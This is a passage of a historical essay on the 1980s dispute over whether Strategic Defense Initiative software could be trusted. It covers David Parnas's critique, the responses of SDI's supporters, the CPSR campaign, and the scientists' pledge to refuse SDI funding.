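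Jarrell replied that the critics were attacking a centralized system that the Pentagon no longer wanted. He pointed to Brilliant Pebbles, a decentralized plan for thousands of small interceptors that would find and ram missiles largely on their own. Private estimates put its software at only 700,000 lines. Jarrell also cited Delta 180, a 1986 experiment in which SDIO tracked and destroyed a rocket in space using about a million lines of code that had taken six months to write and worked the first time. The experiment is evidence that large new programs can work the first time, although it involved only one target and no enemy trying to deceive the experimenters.

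But his account of the official design was too favorable. The plan SDIO adopted in 1988 had six kinds of sensors and weapons, which GAO described as highly interdependent and heavily reliant on a command center. SDIO did not add Brilliant Pebbles until January 1990. And thousands of interceptors that need little communication are still not independent if they all run the same program, because a mistake in that program would be in every interceptor.

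Jarrell also argued that the critics applied a double standard. The United States has never launched a full nuclear attack to test its missiles, yet it bases its security on them. The panel's example of the missile tests explains part of the difference, since engineers can test each missile alone. A retaliatory strike is also easier than missile defense, because cities cannot be disguised or moved, and even a small fraction of the missiles would do terrible damage.

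Still, the charge has some merit if the aim is only to strengthen deterrence. As McCarthy put it, "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." A Soviet planner might hesitate to attack a defense that had a one in five chance of failing completely, but an American president could not give up nuclear missiles and rely on it instead. Many of the exchanges between the two sides are easier to understand once it is clear which of these goals each speaker had in mind.

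Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why people could not build the software with existing methods. He asked the critics, "How good is good enough?" According to Adams, Parnas replied that nobody can call a system good enough without knowing "with high confidence" how well it will work. That requirement is sensible for a shield that replaces deterrence but too strict for a defense meant only to make an attacker less certain. When Lin raised the question of deterrence in 1986, Cohen and Seitz (1986) answered in *Star Wars Software* that their panel had not been asked to propose national policy, which left open how good the software had to be.

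Parnas argued against the more modest goal at Stanford. He said that if Americans could not trust the defense, they would keep their offensive weapons, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as if the defense worked. The United States would then face the Soviet response and gain little. This argument may well be right, but it is about how governments would behave, and Parnas's expertise in software gives him no special authority on that.

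### The argument after the Cold War

By 2002 American planners were thinking about a handful of warheads from a small hostile state, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. Bowyer found that students who accepted Parnas's argument about SDI still tended to think a defense against this smaller threat might work. He suggested that they were imagining a system with far more capacity than the attack required.

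Such a margin also depends on interceptors failing independently, and a decoy that fools one may fool every other one sent after the same warhead. By Bowyer's account, the United States had attempted 20 interceptions in about 15 years, and six had succeeded. None of the targets had made serious use of decoys or other countermeasures, and none of the tests had included a real battle management system.

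Bowyer also describes a dispute about software that TRW had written to tell warheads from decoys. Nira Schwartz, a former employee, alleged that it performed far worse than the company had told the government. A team that examined the allegations concluded that the programs worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Parnas had said that nobody could guarantee a very similar condition.

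Computers now write a great deal of code, and people have produced machine-checked proofs of programs much longer than the 500 lines Parnas considered the limit. These advances weaken his claim that nobody can establish what a large program will do, but they help less with writing a specification that depends on an enemy's secrets. Golden Dome, the missile defense program that President Donald Trump announced in 2025, again includes plans for interceptors in orbit and is meant to counter major powers as well as small ones. Its engineers have far better tools than SDIO had, but they cannot test the system against a full nuclear attack by an opponent who is trying to surprise them.

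## How did CPSR campaign, and did scientists refuse the money?

CPSR set out to explain the software problem to non-programmers. Its members spoke to the public as experts and made most of their moral arguments to one another. According to Finn and DuPont, Lucy Suchman and John Larson wrote in the first newsletter in 1983 that local meetings were a place to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". In public, members were to comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

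This left room for both sides of the group's early disagreement. Suchman could keep asking whether militarized computing was wrong, while Brian Cantwell Smith could make sure outsiders heard about the limits of computers. But the public case always went beyond technical arguments. In the general statement that Smith circulated in 1982, after much debate among members, the group deplored the use of its skills for weapons that contributed "less to our security than to our common peril".

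The argument that nobody should build the defense because nobody can trust its software also depends on the moral premise that it is wrong to stake millions of lives on a machine nobody can trust. Most audiences would accept that premise without discussion, whatever their politics. The argument was less persuasive to people who thought that even an unreliable defense might make Soviet planners hesitate.

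### Slides, speakers and a Senate hearing

Because CPSR was a nonprofit, its guidelines made education its main work and ruled out lobbying for specific legislation. Members could tell any audience why they distrusted the software, but CPSR could not campaign for a bill to cut SDI's budget.

CPSR published a newsletter, sponsored debates such as the one at MIT, and sent a slide show with recorded sound around the country. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter, who toured with the show, thought SDI benefited from a general enthusiasm for computers. Time had put the personal computer on its "man of the year" cover just before Reagan announced the program. Berlin also had a nontechnical objection, that the administration had developed SDI without consulting Congress or its advisers on foreign policy and arms control.

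In 1987 CPSR produced a packet to train other speakers in the case against the software. The following year a CPSR study group examined the National Test Bed, SDIO's planned simulation network.

Members who spoke out took some risks, though most had secure jobs. Managers at Xerox PARC neither supported the activism nor threatened anyone over it. A major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities in a field that depended heavily on military money. Finn and DuPont think members' willingness to give up contracts made the group more credible.

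CPSR also circulated Parnas's papers, and in 1987 it gave him its Norbert Wiener Award for professional and social responsibility, which he lists in his curriculum vitae. He had already testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on December 3, 1985. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* reports that he warned of "catastrophic" failure and told the senators that he did other military work and had no political objection to a space-based defense. He added that his criticisms applied to both centralized and decentralized designs. This mattered because the Eastport panel published its proposal for a decentralized design the same month.

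Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories and Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, disagreed with Parnas at the hearing. Buchsbaum said some critics were demanding perfect software even though a large system could compensate for errors. He cited the telephone network as an example. Parnas rejected the comparison, partly because no enemy was trying to make the network fail.

Cohen expected no breakthroughs in software but thought that programmers could do the job without them. He also suggested that critics were focusing on software because progress in sensors and other hardware had undercut their other technical arguments. Even if he was right about their motives, the software would be just as hard to test. Physicists also still had objections to the hardware. Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* describes a later report in which a panel of the American Physical Society cast doubt on several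 of SDIO's fundamental assumptions.

### Was it right to take part?

In the last of his eight papers, Parnas responded to people who kept telling him they knew nobody could build the SDI software but wanted the program to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest, given that Americans were paying in the hope of a real defense. He said he was no expert on moral questions and offered no answer. Most of the paper is about a more practical objection, that the Defense Department was bad at choosing research.

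Parnas had seen this himself. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review a new computer design, which he found "incredibly inept". In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, a Peace Magazine interview, Parnas (1987) recalled that he and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory needed several years to convince senior officers that it was a waste of money. By then contractors and civil servants depended on the project for their careers. In the eighth paper he also described expensive reports that nobody used, and researchers who took approaches they considered unwise at their customers' request.

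He blamed the officials who chose the projects, whom he called technocrats. He wrote that most were honest and hard-working, but few had succeeded as researchers or built large systems, so they relied on advice from people they happened to know. He considered SDIO typical, and too busy promoting its program to judge the work. Its computing panel included nobody who had built battle management software, and no experts on trajectories or pattern recognition. He added that "all of its members stand to profit from continuation of the program."

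The panel's members had an interest in a favorable answer, since they earned $1,000 a day and more research money would benefit their field. But this is only a reason to check their arguments carefully. The panel went on to tell SDIO that its contractors' designs were infeasible, which a group concerned only with pleasing its sponsor would not have written. Parnas had the same financial interest as the others and gave it up. He expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out and was surprised when he did not.

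He later used the episode to make an argument about the duties of all professionals in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988) and a German essay, *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI", 1987). A student project at Stanford University summarizes his advice in three rules: professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore moral or ethical standards, and should make sure they are solving a real problem. If SDI's goal was unattainable, working on SDI broke the third rule, even if the research along the way was good.

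By 1987 his objections had also become more political. He told Peace Magazine that developing SDI would provoke countermeasures and more nuclear weapons, and that he wanted no further contracts with the American military. Scientists who knew that the defense Reagan had described "isn't real" still told him the program was good for their laboratories. The argument about software in his 1985 papers does not depend on his political views and can be judged separately.

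SDI's supporters replied, reasonably, that the program existed to find out what was possible. In November 1985 some of the scientists and others at a seminar in Washington signed a statement supporting research "to establish the feasibility" of a strategic defense. They also called defense "morally preferable" to the existing nuclear standoff. Thomsen (2018) reprints excerpts in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a classroom case on research ethics, and reminds teachers that researchers do not generally know their results in advance. It would therefore be too strict to demand certainty that SDI would succeed before working on it.

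This reply is stronger for some parts of SDI than for others. An experiment can show whether a laser burns through a missile casing. But Parnas objected that only a nuclear war could show whether the software worked, and if he was right, research could continue for decades without settling the question. Research might still produce better ways of writing programs, and he did not want to stop it. He wanted teams of scientists and engineers to manage such work as part of an ordinary research program, without promising the public a shield. *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (1987) contains both his position and Cohen's opposing one.

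### The boycott

In the spring of 1985, SDIO's office for innovative science, under James Ionson, began an energetic effort to recruit university scientists and received about 3,000 inquiries. Opponents responded with petitions whose signers promised to refuse SDI money.

Late in 1985, Clark Thompson, then an assistant professor, circulated a statement among the computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley (*Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*). The signers called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise" and wrote that they would not apply for or accept support from SDIO. The other signers were Eugene Lawler, Manuel Blum, Richard Karp, Denis Baggi, Domenico Ferrari, Arthur Gill and Pat Grosh. Karp and Blum were among the leading theorists of what computers can do efficiently. The department was not unanimous, since their colleague Alan J. Smith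 sat on the Eastport panel.

The national pledge came from physicists, not CPSR. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright had written a petition at Cornell University, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman had started another at the University of Illinois. The two groups then joined forces. Several sentences in their pledge are almost identical to sentences in Thompson's, so one text probably drew on the other. The central promise was "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which Thomsen takes from a status report that Gronlund released on May 13, 1986.

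Neither group of signers mentioned software. Both wrote that a defense reliable enough to protect the American population was "not technically feasible", which the Berkeley group qualified with "in the foreseeable future". This was stronger than Parnas's claim that nobody could know whether such a defense would work. Both groups also predicted that a more limited defense would intensify the arms race. The signers were therefore judging Soviet behavior as well as engineering, and physicists and computer scientists had no special authority on Soviet behavior.

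The national pledge also gave reasons to refuse SDI money even for harmless work. It warned that officials could classify successful projects and that universities could be drawn into secret research. It also argued that anyone who accepted the funds lent a university's name to the program when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress, so even a researcher who privately opposed SDI would "contribute to the political acceptance" of it.

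Support was strongest in physics. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, Physics Today reported that November. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 physics faculty and senior researchers had signed by October, as had 25 of the 42 mathematicians, according to The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985). Elliott Lieb, one of the organizers there, expected that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers.

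On May 13, 1986, the organizers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged to refuse SDI money. The pledge had majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In October the Christian Science Monitor gave a total of nearly 7,000, including almost 60 percent of the faculty in 20 of the top-ranked physics departments. The historian Rebecca Slayton found in *Speaking as scientists* that physicists reached some agreement by appealing to natural laws, while computing professionals remained split between theory and practice.

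Scientists in government and industrial laboratories could rarely choose who funded their work, and for some, such a pledge would have meant promising to resign. About a dozen instead sponsored a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to "exploratory research". They included John Backus, who had led the creation of the programming language FORTRAN, and Kenneth Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system.

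Petitions show only the views of the people who sign them, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling company to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They opposed deploying a missile defense by 62 to 23 percent, but favored basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. The second result is hard to dismiss because the sponsor had no wish to find support for SDI research. Most physicists apparently agreed with the boycotters about the program but did not think the research itself was wrong.

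### Pressure from both directions

Supporters were slower to organize. In the autumn of 1985, people on both sides at Cornell and Illinois thought a counter-petition unlikely. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to scientists who wanted SDI contracts. Some opponents there had first hoped to ban the research from campus but gave up the idea.

By the following May, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World had about 90 members, around half of them physicists. Its acting chairman was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific and unwise" to rush to oppose SDI at such an early stage. The pledge had many times more signatures than the committee had members, but Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden of SDIO replied that only a small percentage of the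 country's scientists and engineers had signed it. He added that very little SDI research was basic research, so a boycott by university physicists would not affect most of the program.

Some people who disliked SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed "deep concern" about the program's goals but urged extreme caution in restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Siekevitz answered that politicians had also exerted pressure by deciding to offer the money.

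Some evidence supported Siekevitz's point. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he was not particularly interested in funding people who were "outspoken" in rejecting the department's aims, even for basic research. In September 1985 the regents of the University of Michigan resolved to encourage faculty who wished to take part in SDI research. But Ruina worried about untenured researchers as much as famous ones. A young scientist whose senior colleagues had all signed the pledge might find it hard not to sign, even though it was voluntary.

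SDIO still found researchers. By October 1985 Ionson said he had more than 3,000 proposals. About a fifth to a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty at Cornell, where the boycott had begun, had expressed some interest in contracts. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one engineer there, J.R. Shealy, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. To Shealy the program was a way to pay for his own research and had little to do with shooting down missiles. Parnas had criticized this attitude, although growing crystals was useful whether or not anyone ever built the defense.

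Scientists who refused SDI money could still accept other military funding. By 1987 the Pentagon oversaw more than half of government-sponsored research in mathematics and computer science, according to a study reported in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Star Wars’ May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*.

The organizers had wanted publicity at least as much as they wanted to deprive SDI of researchers. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, said that one important aim was to show the public that scientists did not think SDI would work. The organizers had some success in putting their colleagues' opinions on record, but less in changing the public's. The share of Americans who thought such a defense could work went from 62 percent in a January 1985 poll to 58 percent that November.

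### What happened to SDI and CPSR

Science for the People (1988) published an article early that year subtitled "How scientists are stopping SDI". Congress had increased the program's funding each year, from $1.62 billion in fiscal 1985 to $3.53 billion in 1987. But the 1987 amount was almost $2 billion less than Reagan had requested, and earlier cuts had forced managers to limit work on several technologies. These figures come from Physics Today's *SDI: Losing momentum over what is affordable and possible* (1987), which also describes a letter from 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, who objected that the program was rushing toward a premature decision.

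Software was only one of SDI's difficulties. Its sensors could not yet distinguish warheads from decoys, and putting the system into orbit might have taken 2,000 shuttle launches. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, thought the program was failing for technological, strategic and financial reasons, but mainly for political ones. Even some supporters in Congress wanted simpler ground-based defenses because they doubted voters would pay for another decade of research. Alexander Haig, whose statements had led Ornstein to start the mailing list behind CPSR, agreed with them.

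The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 then removed the main reason for preparing to stop thousands of warheads. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defenses against shorter-range missiles. Finn and DuPont put SDI's cost at $22 billion over eight years. Bottoms, in *Back from the Dark Side*, counted more than $38 billion over a longer period ending in January 1997. Ornstein still called the program "a rat hole" after leaving CPSR.

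According to Bowyer, some of Reagan's admirers argue that the money achieved its purpose anyway, because Soviet efforts to respond to SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union, whether or not the defense could ever have worked. If they are right, SDI succeeded without anyone having to trust the software, and the critics' technical argument is unaffected.

The critics' influence is clearest in the technical debate. The Eastport panel conceded much of Parnas's case before recommending a different design, and Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine the software. Any specific cut in SDI's funding is much harder to attribute to the critics, because members of Congress also had to consider budgets, arms control and the physicists' objections.

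CPSR peaked in 1988 and 1989, with 3,100 members in 21 chapters, then lost members quickly as the Cold War ended and its money ran short. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group concerned with online rights, helped to rescue it with a $275,000 gift for work on civil liberties, which became CPSR's main subject. The organization dissolved in 2013.
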